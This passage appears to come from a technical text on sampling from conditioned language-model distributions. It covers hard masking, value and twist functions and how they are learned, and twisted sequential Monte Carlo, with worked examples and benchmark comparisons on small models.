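If we replace h with the maximum over continuations, then for a yes-or-no property it is 1 when some continuation of the prefix satisfies the property and 0 otherwise. The next-token rule then removes every token that makes the property impossible to satisfy and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Popular tools use this method, called hard masking, to make language models produce valid code or data files, and filters that block forbidden words work in much the same way.

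Hard masking guarantees the property, but it usually produces the wrong distribution. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with "Sure" or "Sorry" as the first token, each with probability 1/2. The base model reaches a safe ending with probability 0.02 after "Sure" and 0.98 after "Sorry". The overall chance of a safe ending is 0.5, so conditioning on a safe ending gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 × 0.02/0.5 = 2%. A sampler that masks only the final tokens that would make the response unsafe leaves "Sure" at 50%, because both openings can still end safely. Half of its responses therefore start to comply, then switch at the last moment to a safe ending that the base model would rarely have written.

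Repeated rescaling causes the distortion. After "Sure", the mask removes 98% of the base model's probability, and the sampler multiplies the remaining 2% by 50. After "Sorry", it multiplies the remaining 98% by only 1.02. In general, masking divides a response's base probability by the product of the shares of probability that the mask leaves at each token, whereas conditioning divides every acceptable response's base probability by the same number, Z. Masking therefore favours responses along which the mask removes more probability.

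Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the same next-token probabilities as conditioning at a given prefix if and only if h is the same for all allowed tokens. This is why masking works for "contains no c" in the uniform abc model, where h is the same after a and b. It fails for "contains exactly one c". Any first letter can still lead to success, so masking leaves all three at 1/3, which makes the strings ac and bc twice as likely as ca and cb.

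They also bound the error. Let Γ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of h among the allowed tokens. The KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the conditioned one is at most log Γ, and the total variation distance is at most √(½ log Γ). In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, Γ is 49. The actual divergence is 1.27, against a bound of 3.89. The actual total variation distance is 0.48, but the bound of 1.39 is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

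This happens whenever Γ is above about 7.4. Calculating the worst case directly gives a tighter bound, (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1). This is 0.75 for Γ = 49. For Γ = 1.1 it is 0.024, compared with 0.22 from the published bound. So masking distorts very little when the allowed tokens have similar prospects. But with safety, the prospects after compliance and after refusal can differ greatly.

These limits apply to a single token, and a response has many tokens. Since every output passes the check, users can't see the distortion by inspecting outputs one at a time. Pachet and Roy call it a hidden bias, and note that users of such methods generally don't know which acceptable outputs they are missing.

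Lowering the sampling temperature causes a similar problem. It raises each token's probability to a power and rescales, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Papagiannis and colleagues point out that this differs from raising the probability of the whole response to the same power. The two methods give the same distribution only if the correction for the remaining tokens is the same for every candidate token.

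### Why h is hard to compute

Computing h(x) directly means adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible continuations.

The backward recursion is fast if the base model's next token depends only on the previous one and a simple machine with a few internal states can check the property. With 1,000 possible tokens and a ten-state machine, the recursion needs 10,000 values of h per position, one for each combination of last token and machine state. Pachet and Roy point out that no such table works in general for modern language models, because they use the entire prefix. Even filling a gap before a fixed final sentence requires conditioning on a future event.

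The trouble can come from the base model or from the property. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the property is trivial (a certain length) and the base model does something complicated. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) gives the opposite example. Its strings consist of a logical formula, written in zeros and ones, followed by true-or-false values that make the formula true. Each string's weight is its probability under a base model that picks 0, 1 or the end marker with probability 1/3 each at every step. This base model is as simple as the abc model, and a judge can check a finished string quickly by putting the values into the formula.

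But once the conditioned model has written a formula, giving the next symbol the right probability requires working out whether any solution starts with a 1. Lin and colleagues show how to alter any formula so that the answer determines whether the original has a solution. Deciding this is an NP-complete problem, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method solves every case.

Training doesn't remove this difficulty. Lin and colleagues allow unlimited data and computation for finding a model's parameters, and require only that the number of parameters and the model's running time grow at most polynomially with string length. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, there are distributions for which no such model can compute the exact next-symbol probabilities, or even a randomised estimate within a fixed factor of them. This remains true when every string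 has a positive probability.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem that assumes only P ≠ NP. For some efficient base model and some efficient yes-or-no judge, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the set of responses that the conditioned model can produce. Every such model either sometimes writes an unacceptable response or can never write some of the acceptable ones.

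Rohatgi and colleagues also state that computing the exact value function is typically intractable. For example, a base model might write T random bits and a judge might accept only one secret string. Exact values of h already encode that string, since h is zero after every wrong bit, and a sampler that has them finds it after about 2T proposals. Without them, the sampler has to try about 2^T complete strings. So h can't be computed from a modest number of judgements on finished responses, because those judgements would then be enough to find the string.

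These results all concern worst cases, and none of the proofs covers harmlessness. A reader can often tell from the first sentence whether a reply is going to be harmful, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that an approximate value is sometimes easy to compute when the exact one isn't. As with Z, one can estimate h by letting the base model finish the prefix many times and counting the successes. The next-token rule depends on ratios, so the relative error matters, and it is larger when h is small. With 100 completions, the typical error is about 1.4% of the true value when h is 0.98, and 70% when h is 0.02. Reducing the error to 10% when h is 0.02 takes 4,900 completions.

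Estimating h by sampling completions also takes a lot of compute. Checking 20 candidate tokens with 100 completions each, at every position of a 500-token response, requires a million completions, so developers usually train a network to predict h.

### Can an ordinary language model look ahead?

A fine-tuned chatbot usually has no separate network for h, so to match the target, its own next-token probabilities have to include the lookahead. Next-token prediction allows this. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, then exponentiates and normalises the logits. By the h-transform, the conditioned model's logit for v is the base model's logit plus log h(xv).

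Blondel and colleagues compare next-token models with energy-based models, which assign a single score to a complete response and normalise over all responses. The target of KL-penalised fine-tuning is an energy-based model, and reinforcement learning trains a next-token model to match it. They prove that the two kinds of model correspond one to one if the scores can be arbitrary functions.

Converting a next-token model into an energy-based one takes computation proportional to the vocabulary size times the length. The reverse conversion requires the backward recursion, and its computation grows exponentially with length. But developers who have samples from the target distribution can sometimes avoid the explicit conversion by training on them. A model that learns to predict the next tokens in those samples perfectly implicitly accounts for the values of h, without anyone computing them.

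Blondel and colleagues tested this on tiny artificial languages, where they could calculate everything exactly. They trained one network to predict the next token and another, which could see the whole sequence at once, to score complete sequences. Both networks reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The researchers see their theory as a reply to critics who think next-token prediction is inherently short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues think the training objective is fine and the difficulty is finding a network that reaches its minimum.

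That difficulty may be severe, because the network has to estimate how good each next token is locally and also summarise all possible futures, from the preceding tokens alone. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can approximate the required logits arbitrarily closely. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because the theorem allows the network to be enormous. A large enough network could store the answer for every prefix up to a given length.

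A model can also avoid this difficulty by writing hidden text before its answer. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows why the order of writing matters, using documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can easily produce these documents by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. If factoring is hard, as cryptography usually assumes, an efficient next-token model that has to write the product first can't produce them. For long enough numbers, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99.

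If the model could choose the primes in a private scratchpad before writing the document, the problem would disappear. Lin and colleagues prove that such hidden text greatly extends what next-token models can represent, as long as it isn't confined to the end. But the probability of a visible response then becomes hard to compute, because many different hidden texts could have led to it. A scratchpad helps less when a user supplies the large number in the prompt and asks for its factors, because the model can't choose the primes first and still has to factor the number.

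## How twist functions are learned

A learned twist function, ψ_t, is a network that takes an unfinished response as input and estimates h up to a constant factor that depends only on the prefix length.

Some twists need no training. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) mentions designing them by hand, for instance by favouring partial sentences that already contain words typical of the required grammatical construction. This works when early signs of a property are easy to list, which is rarely true of harmlessness.

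The training methods differ in which prefixes they make the twist accurate on. The target reaches a prefix x h(x)/Z times as often as the base model does. If Z is 0.001 and the base model has a 0.5 chance of success from x, the target reaches x 500 times as often. A good sampler mostly visits such prefixes, but they are rare in the base model's own text, so a network trained on that text gets few examples of them.

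### Predicting how a response will turn out

The most direct method is to let the base model write many complete responses, have the judge label each one, and train a network to predict the label from the beginning of the response. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this with a classifier. A successful response of 20 tokens gives 20 training examples, one for each prefix, all with the label 1. The network minimises the cross-entropy loss

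−[φ(s) × log ψ(x) + (1 − φ(s)) × log(1 − ψ(x))],

averaged over responses s and their prefixes x. The same prefix can lead to success in one response and failure in another, and the best single prediction is the fraction of successes, which is h(x). The squared error (ψ(x) − φ(s))² has the same minimiser, and it also works for potentials larger than 1.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the definition of h requires the base model to generate the continuations, but the prefixes can come from anywhere. Developers usually take the prefixes from the base model too, because each complete response then supplies examples at every prefix length. The learned twist function's error is therefore small on average over the base model's prefixes.

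That is a problem when the property is rare. At Z = 0.001, 10,000 complete responses contain only 10 successes on average, and those 10 have to represent every way of succeeding. Errors on small values also barely change the squared-error loss. For a prefix with h = 0.001, an estimate of 0.0005 roughly halves the chance that the sampler continues that way, but raises the expected squared error by only 0.025% above its minimum. The same error raises cross-entropy by 2.4%.

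Yang and Klein learned an extremely rare property by splitting it into parts. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Their training data was 10 million pieces of text from GPT-2, which contained essentially no correct couplets. But many pieces met one of the three requirements, so they trained a separate predictor for each and added the predicted log-probabilities. With this guidance, GPT-2 completed 44% of the couplets correctly, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning and none without guidance or fine-tuning. Adding log-probabilities assumes that the requirements are independent given the prefix. The parts of a safety condition often aren't independent, because a response that complies with a harmful request may violate several at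 once.

Another remedy is to count each success more heavily. Yang and Klein didn't do this but thought it would probably have helped. If each success counts w times, however, the network's best prediction changes from h to wh/(wh + 1 − h), which is roughly proportional to h only when wh is small. The developer therefore has to convert the output back to h before using it as a twist.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a network using squared error with a graded reward as the label, so the network learns the average reward of the finished response. The sampler then multiplies each token's base probability by exp(β × average reward). Zhao and colleagues point out that sampling from the tilt requires the average of exp(β·reward) instead. Suppose, for example, that a prefix leads to a reward of 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. At β = 10, the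 tilt multiplies its probability by 221 relative to a prefix that always leads to 0, while controlled decoding multiplies it by 1.1. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for a different objective, which balances reward against KL divergence one token at a time.

### Making neighbouring tokens agree

Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, trains the twist to satisfy the same recursion as h, whose value at each prefix is the average of its values one token later. For an unfinished prefix, the loss is

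(log of the sum over v of p₀(v | x)ψ(xv) − log ψ(x))²,

and for a finished response it is (log φ(s) − log ψ(s))². During each update, the algorithm holds the sum fixed, so that ψ(x) moves towards the average of the later values and not the other way round. If the loss reaches zero on every prefix, ψ equals h. Mudgal and colleagues use a version without the logarithms, again with the average reward in place of h. The logarithmic version needs a potential above zero, so a strict yes-or-no property requires some smoothing.

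This method needs only prefixes, the base model's next-token probabilities and the judge's scores for some complete responses. The base model doesn't have to complete the prefixes. The text can come from an old dataset or from a sampler that already uses the current twist. The developer can therefore choose the text on which to keep the error small, which helps when the property is rare.

The drawback is that this loss measures only the disagreement between neighbours. The judge's scores enter at the end of the response, and the values pass backwards from there one token at a time. If every step is off by 1% in the same direction, the value 100 tokens before the end is off by a factor of 2.7. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes soft Q-learning, which controls the local error from one step to the next, from regression on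 completed responses, which controls a global error because it compares each prefix directly with the outcome.

Path consistency learning is a relative of soft Q-learning that involves a second next-token model, q. Its loss for a prefix x and the token v that follows it is

(log ψ(xv) − log ψ(x) − log(q(v | x)/p₀(v | x)))².

This is zero when q follows the h-transform exactly and ψ is the true value function. The loss uses only the token that occurs in the text, so it needs no sum over the vocabulary. Summing the differences over several tokens before squaring compares values further apart, so the judge's score is passed back to the start of the text in fewer steps.

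### Telling target prefixes from base prefixes

Lawson, Raventós and colleagues (2022) learn twists in *SIXO* by training a classifier to recognise where a sample came from. They designed the method for models of hidden processes, such as the state of a neuron's membrane, that can be observed only through measurements. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to language models.

The classifier is trained on equal numbers of prefixes from the target and the base model. For the best possible classifier, the log-odds that a prefix x came from the target are log(σ(x)/p₀(x)), where σ(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities that a response from the target and the base model, respectively, starts with x. This equals log h(x) − log Z, so exponentiating the log-odds gives the twist h(x), up to a constant factor.

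FUDGE also trains a classifier, but to distinguish successes from failures, so its odds are h/(1 − h). SIXO trains its classifier to distinguish successes from all base model samples, including successes, which makes the odds proportional to h. Half of SIXO's training examples come from the target, so they include many of the prefixes that matter when the property is rare, but the method needs a source of those target examples.

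### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that trains the twist by comparing two distributions over prefixes. For each length t, the current twist defines a distribution

π_t(x) = p₀(x)ψ_t(x)/Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the twist is exact, π_t is the distribution of the target's own prefixes, σ_t. Contrastive twist learning minimises KL(σ_t‖π_t), summed over all lengths.

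Only two parts of this divergence depend on the network's parameters: the average of −log ψ_t under the target, and log Z_t. The gradient of log Z_t is the average gradient of log ψ_t under π_t. So the direction that reduces the loss is

(average of ∇log ψ_t under σ_t) − (average of ∇log ψ_t under π_t).

The positive term raises the twist on prefixes that are likely under the target distribution, while the negative term lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the distribution defined by the current twist. The terms cancel when the two distributions match.

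For example, in the uniform two-letter model with the property "contains exactly one c", the target starts with c half the time and with a or b a quarter of the time each. The first-letter twist ψ starts at 1 everywhere, so π₁ is initially the base model and gives each letter 1/3. If each letter has its own adjustable log ψ, the first update is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for c and 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12 for a and b. One step of size 1 raises the chance of starting with c from 33% to 39%. Training stops when that chance reaches 50%, where ψ(c) is twice ψ(a), just as the true value for c, 2/3, is twice the true value for a, 1/3.

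The divergence is an average over the target's prefixes and depends on ratios, so the method keeps relative errors small on the prefixes a good sampler visits most. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because it is also mass-covering, since a twist that is far too low on some early prefix would make a sampler discard prefixes that could have led to good completions. Twists that are far too high are harder to catch, because nothing lowers them on prefixes that training never samples.

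The negative term needs samples from π_t, which usually can't be drawn directly. Zhao and colleagues draw prefixes from the base model or the twist-guided model and reweight them. SIXO draws its negative examples directly from the base model, so they are always exact.

### Where positive samples come from

SIXO and contrastive twist learning both need samples from the target, the distribution the twist is supposed to help us sample from. There are several ways around this circularity.

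Rejection sampling gives exact samples, and cutting off each accepted response at every length t gives a target prefix for each t. But at Z = 0.001, each accepted response takes 1,000 attempts on average. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues conditioned a small story-writing model on a classifier being more than 99% sure that the story was toxic, and one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

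Importance weighting benefits from a better sampler. As in distributional policy gradients, we draw complete responses from some model q and weight each by p₀(s)φ(s)/q(s), but here we rescale the weights to add up to 1. The approximation improves with the number of responses. If q is the base model and Z is 0.001, 90% of batches of 100 responses contain no success and so lack the positive term. If a partly trained twist raises the success rate to 5%, only 0.6% of batches contain no success. Learning may therefore take a long time to start, but can then speed up as the twist improves.

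When the condition can take many values, we can also get exact samples without rejection by drawing a response from the base model and then drawing its label. The pair is a sample from their joint distribution, so the response is an exact sample from the base model conditioned on that label. Zhao and colleagues used this to train a twist for filling gaps in text. They sampled 25 tokens from the base model and treated the last 10 as the label, which made the first 15 an exact sample of what comes before that ending. Their twist network takes the label as an additional input, so one network works for every possible ending.

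Drawing the response first and then labeling it doesn't help with a single rare label. If the base model's response to a prompt is harmless one time in a thousand, the label "harmless" comes up just as rarely. For a fixed safety condition, the method is the same as rejection sampling.

### Explicit and implicit value functions

All of these methods can produce an explicit value function, which is a network with a separate output for each prefix. After imperfect training, the output at one token will generally differ from the average of the outputs one token later, and this difference is called the Bellman error.

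Rohatgi and colleagues call a learned value function consistent if it is the exact value function of some potential, even the wrong one. Take the property "contains no c" in the two-letter model, where the true value after a is 2/3. A twist that gives 0.7 after a and 1 to both aa and ab is inconsistent, because its average over the next letter is 2/3, not 0.7. If it gave 1.05 to aa and ab, and its value at the start changed to match, it would be consistent, because it would be the exact value function of a potential that slightly favours strings starting with a. Consistency therefore doesn't imply accuracy. A twist of 1 everywhere is also consistent, but it leaves the base model unchanged.

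A fine-tuned model has an implicit value function that is always consistent. If q is the fine-tuned model, define ψ(x) = q(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the prefix. Averaging this ratio over the base model's next tokens gives

sum over v of p₀(v | x) × q(xv)/p₀(xv) = sum over v of q(xv)/p₀(x) = q(x)/p₀(x),

which is ψ(x) again. So ψ is the exact value function of the potential q(s)/p₀(s), provided that q never writes anything the base model can't. However badly fine-tuning went, the result is an exact reweighting of the base model by some potential, and the only question is how far that potential is from the intended one.

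Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when a sampler follows a value function token by token, a consistent value function's error does not grow with the length of the response, but an inconsistent value function's error can. They suggest that this explains an earlier observation that implicit value functions guide sampling better than explicit ones, although implicit ones may be harder to learn.

Explicit twists leave the base model unchanged, and a developer can train a new twist for each property. But sampling then requires evaluating both the base model and the twist at every token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the extra pass through a network as a drawback. A smaller twist network takes less time to run but is less accurate.

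### Comparisons and current practice

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, a 33-million-parameter model wrote stories, and the potential was a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium wrote product reviews, and the potential was a classifier's probability of a one-star rating. In the third, the story model filled 15-token gaps before a given ending. Two of the methods, distributional policy gradients and PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), fine-tune a model directly. The table gives KL(σ‖q), where q is either the fine-tuned model or the base model guided by the twist, and lower is better.

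| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Contrastive twist learning did best on the first two tasks, where the positive samples came from importance weighting. On the third, where exact samples were available, SIXO beat it and distributional policy gradients beat both. In the other direction, KL(q‖σ), PPO did best on toxic stories, as expected, since it minimises that divergence. FUDGE did worst among the twist methods on two of the three tasks, which fits its reliance on the base model's prefixes. The models were small and the texts short, so the ranking may not hold for a modern chatbot.

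No method has since replaced the others. In 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues described regression on completed responses as a popular recent approach, and used it to train small networks that take the language model's internal state as input. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses contrastive twist learning. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) trains a contrastive twist for models that don't generate output from left to right. The trained network estimates each value in a single pass, whereas earlier methods for these models averaged over many completions and took time proportional to the number of completions.

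Contrastive learning also has difficulty with rare properties. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) uses the toxic stories again. With the classifier's probability as the potential, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories. Raising that probability to the tenth power cut acceptance to 0.06%, and a small twist network then learned poorly. Zhao and colleagues had obtained useful twists for a property that was probably rarer still, so the size of the network may be part of the problem.

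To address this, they move the base model closer to the target. They sample stories with the current twist, fine-tune the base model on them, and train a new twist for the resulting model p₁. To keep the target the same, they replace the potential φ with p₀φ/p₁. The stories became more toxic with each round, approaching the level of exact samples from the target. KL(σ‖q) for the guided model fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two.

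That is still a large divergence. The acceptance rate and average toxicity that Kim and colleagues report imply that the base model's KL divergence from the target is at most about 6.6. So on this measure the guided model was no closer to the target than the base model, even though its stories were far more toxic. This is probably because the guided model had learned only some of the ways a story can be toxic, and a mass-covering divergence penalises such gaps heavily.

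## Sampling with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several partial responses at once, using a learned twist to drop some and copy others as they grow. This lets it abandon a bad start, whereas a sampler that simply follows the twist token by token has to finish whatever it has begun, such as a response that opens with "Sure". SMC also corrects for the twist's errors at the end, when the judge can score the finished responses.

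### The algorithm

The sampler keeps K partial responses, called particles. Besides the base model p₀, the twist ψ_t and the true potential φ, it needs a proposal q, which is the distribution that the next tokens come from. The proposal can be the base model itself, and it must not rule out any token that the target might use. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the sampler does three things at every token t:

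1. It draws a next token for each particle from q and appends it.
2. It gives each particle the weight

   w_t = [p₀(s_t | s₁…s_{t−1}) / q(s_t | s₁…s_{t−1})] × [ψ_t(s₁…s_t) / ψ_{t−1}(s₁…s_{t−1})].

3. It draws K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. These replace the old set. A particle with a high weight may appear several times in the new set, and one with a low weight may disappear.

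The ratio p₀/q corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. The ratio of twists is above 1 if the new token improved the particle's prospects. The previous round of resampling already favoured particles with a high ψ_{t−1}, so dividing by ψ_{t−1} avoids counting the same prospects twice. The twist before the first token, ψ₀, is 1.

At the last token, the sampler replaces ψ_T by φ(s), the judge's verdict on the finished response. It then returns either one particle, again drawn with probability proportional to its weight, or all K particles with their weights.

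### A run with four particles

Take the uniform two-letter model of a, b and c with the property "contains exactly one c". The true chance of success is 2/3 after a c and 1/3 after an a or a b. Suppose a learned twist gives 0.75 and 0.25 instead, so that it overrates c. The proposal is the base model, which makes p₀/q equal to 1 throughout. Four particles draw the first letters a, a, b and c:

| First letter | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
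|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| a | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| b | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| c | 0.75 | 1/2 | 2 |

Suppose resampling picks c twice, one of the a's, and b. The base model adds a second letter to each, giving ca, cc, ac and bb. The last weight is φ divided by the twist at the first letter, so it is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for ca, 1/0.25 = 4 for ac, and 0 for cc and bb because they lack the property. The sampler therefore returns ac with probability 3/4 and ca with probability 1/4.

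The string ac gets three times the weight of ca because the twist made its first letter three times less likely to survive resampling. These two effects cancel only roughly with four particles, but with very many particles they cancel and the sampler returns ac and ca equally often, as in the target distribution.

Multiplying the average weights of the two steps gives an estimate of Z. The averages are 0.375 and 1.33, so the estimate is 0.5. The true value is 4/9, or about 0.44.

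### Letting the twist choose the tokens

Two of the four particles in that run ended in failure because the base model chose their second letters without regard to the property. Zhao and colleagues instead build the twist into the proposal:

q(v | x) = p₀(v | x)ψ(xv) / (sum over u of p₀(u | x)ψ(xu)).

They call this the twist-induced proposal. It is the next-token rule of the h-transform with the learned twist in place of h. Substituting it into the formula for the weight gives

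w = (sum over u of p₀(u | x)ψ(xu)) / ψ(x),

which doesn't contain the new token v. For a given prefix, the next weight is therefore the same whichever token the sampler draws. Its variance is zero, so no other proposal can do better. In the example, each particle starts with c with probability 0.6, and all of them get the weight 0.417.

Weights can still differ between prefixes, because each weight is the average of the twist's values one token later divided by its current value. If the twist is exact, the two are equal, so every weight after the first is 1 and every particle is an exact sample from the target. But an inaccurate twist can also give equal weights. For example, a twist of 1 everywhere does so until the last token, when the judge may reject every particle.

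The same thing happens with a fine-tuned model q and its implicit value function, ψ(x) = q(x)/p₀(x). With q as the proposal, the two ratios in the weight cancel exactly, so the weights provide no information for resampling until the response is finished. SMC then amounts to drawing finished responses from q and weighting them by p₀φ/q.

The twist-induced proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues give their twist network one output per token, so a single pass computes all the values. The judge is usually a separate network that would have to run once for every candidate last token, so they propose that token using a learned approximation of φ and use the importance weight to correct for the difference between the approximation and φ.

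### What holds when the twists are wrong

The weights along one response's history multiply to p₀(s)φ(s)/q(s), because each twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and so cancels. The algorithm therefore targets σ even if the twists are poor, and adding particles brings its output closer to σ. If the property is yes-or-no, an unacceptable response has weight zero, so the sampler can return one only if all K particles fail. The twist must be positive wherever success is possible, because a prefix with a twist of zero never survives.

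The estimate of Z is also unbiased, so its average over many runs is exactly Z for any number of particles and any positive twist. In the example, with the first letters fixed at a, a, b and c, resampling picks a prefix x with probability proportional to ψ(x). A particle that starts with x has a last weight of h(x)/ψ(x) on average. The twist therefore cancels, and the estimate averages to the mean of the true values, (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/4 = 5/12. Averaging that over all possible first letters gives Z = 4/9. Zhao and colleagues prove the general case by treating a whole run, with all its tokens and resampling choices, as one draw in a larger space.

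A sampler can give an unbiased estimate of Z and still return a response that is not an exact sample from the target. For example, with one particle and the base model as the proposal, the estimate is φ(s), which is 1 with probability Z and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, but the response is a draw from the base model.

Using ten particles may not help much. If Z is 0.01 and the sampler draws ten responses from the base model without resampling, 90% of runs contain no acceptable response and give an estimate of 0 for Z. The other runs give estimates of 0.1 or more, and the average across all runs is 0.01. But each run returns one response, so the failed runs count as much as the successful ones. The returned responses would have the right proportions only if each were weighted by its run's estimate of Z.

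*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distribution of a returned response approaches the target as the number of particles grows, provided the twists are accurate enough. It also shows that a small number of particles can fail on long responses when the base model is the proposal, even if the twists are perfect.

### When all particles share one ancestor

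Resampling reduces the variety of the particles. Even if all K weights are equal, each particle has about a 37% chance of not being picked in any of the K draws, in which case it is dropped. With resampling at every token, it takes about 2K steps on average for all the particles to descend from a single earlier one. Population geneticists use the same calculation to estimate how long ago a group's common ancestor lived. A sampler that writes 500-token responses with 100 particles and resamples at every token will therefore typically produce 100 responses that share about their first 300 tokens.

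Unequal weights make this happen much faster. If one of ten particles has 100 times the weight of each of the others, there is a 42% chance that all ten survivors are copies of it. If the twist overrated that particle, the last weight can't correct the error, because the sampler can only draw from the survivors. Someone who uses such a run to study how a chatbot responds to a harmful request may see 100 responses that all open with the same refusal, which provide little more evidence about openings than one response would. Separate runs restore the variety but require more computation.

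A common way to slow the loss is to resample only when the weights have become very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals K, the number of particles, when all weights are equal, and 1 when one particle has all the weight. The four weights in the example give exactly 3. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) resample when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as K/3. Otherwise they keep each particle's weight and multiply it by that particle's weight from the next step.

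### Bounding log Z from both sides

SMC can also measure how far a fine-tuned model is from the conditioned distribution, even if the model came from a completely different method. Rearranging the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖σ) = log Z − (average of log(p₀(s)φ(s)/q(s)) over responses from q)

KL(σ‖q) = (average of log(p₀(s)φ(s)/q(s)) over responses from σ) − log Z.

The average over q is easy to estimate because we can sample as many responses from the model as we like, but the average over σ requires exact samples from the target. The remaining unknown in both equations is log Z.

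Averaging the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z over many runs gives a lower bound on log Z. If half of all runs estimate Z as 0.1 and half as 0.3, the estimates average to the true value, 0.2, but their logarithms average to log 0.173.

To get an upper bound on log Z, Zhao and colleagues include an exact sample from the target distribution among the K particles. One particle copies this sample token by token, and resampling always keeps at least one copy of it. The other K − 1 particles develop as usual, though resampling may replace some of them with copies of the exact sample. Including the exact sample guarantees a good response that an ordinary run might have missed, so the estimates of Z tend to be too high, and the average of their logarithms is at least log Z.

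The tilt with β = 2 from the earlier two-letter example, which rewards strings without a c, shows how the bounds behave. Its log Z is 1.35. If the sampler draws whole strings from the base model and never resamples, exact calculation gives these bounds:

| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.38 |

With one particle, the lower bound is the base model's value of J, the KL-penalised training objective. More particles tighten both bounds. The gap between the bounds also limits the sampler's error, because the two KL divergences between the target and the distribution of a single returned response add up to at most the gap. With ten particles, the gap is 0.07.

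One exact sample is enough to run the upper bound once, but a reliable average needs more. If the sampler always misses a type of response that makes up 10% of the target, the lower bound alone won't reveal it. An exact sample of the missing type would raise the upper bound sharply, but there is a 12% chance that a set of 20 exact samples doesn't include one. Without any exact samples, the upper bound can't be computed and KL(σ‖q) can't be estimated directly.

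### Early results on small models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested these tools on models that were small even then, with responses of 10 to 20 tokens. The first test used the story model from the previous section, with a target that allowed only stories the classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They trained a twist with contrastive learning and compared ways of estimating log Z.

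Drawing whole stories from the base model generally produced no qualifying story, so the lower bound was useless. Keeping the base model as the proposal but resampling with the learned twist gave tight bounds, though only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no visible difference with that proposal, since the twist had already influenced the choice of every token. For short responses and a good twist, most of the benefit may therefore come from guided sampling rather than resampling.

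They then measured both KL divergences for models trained by different methods on the three tasks from the previous section. They estimated log Z from runs with 500 particles. For the toxic stories and the one-star reviews, they estimated the averages from 2,000 responses by each model and 2,000 exact samples from the target, which took several hours to collect for the stories. An error in log Z would shift all the methods by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect their ranking. Each cell gives KL(q‖σ) first and KL(σ‖q) second:

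| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxic stories, PPO got closest to the target in KL(q‖σ), the divergence it minimises, but contrastive twist learning and distributional policy gradients both did better in KL(σ‖q). We would expect this pattern if PPO had dropped some modes, producing convincing toxic stories but too few of some kinds that the target includes. A developer who measured only KL(q‖σ) would have ranked PPO first and missed this sign of dropped modes.

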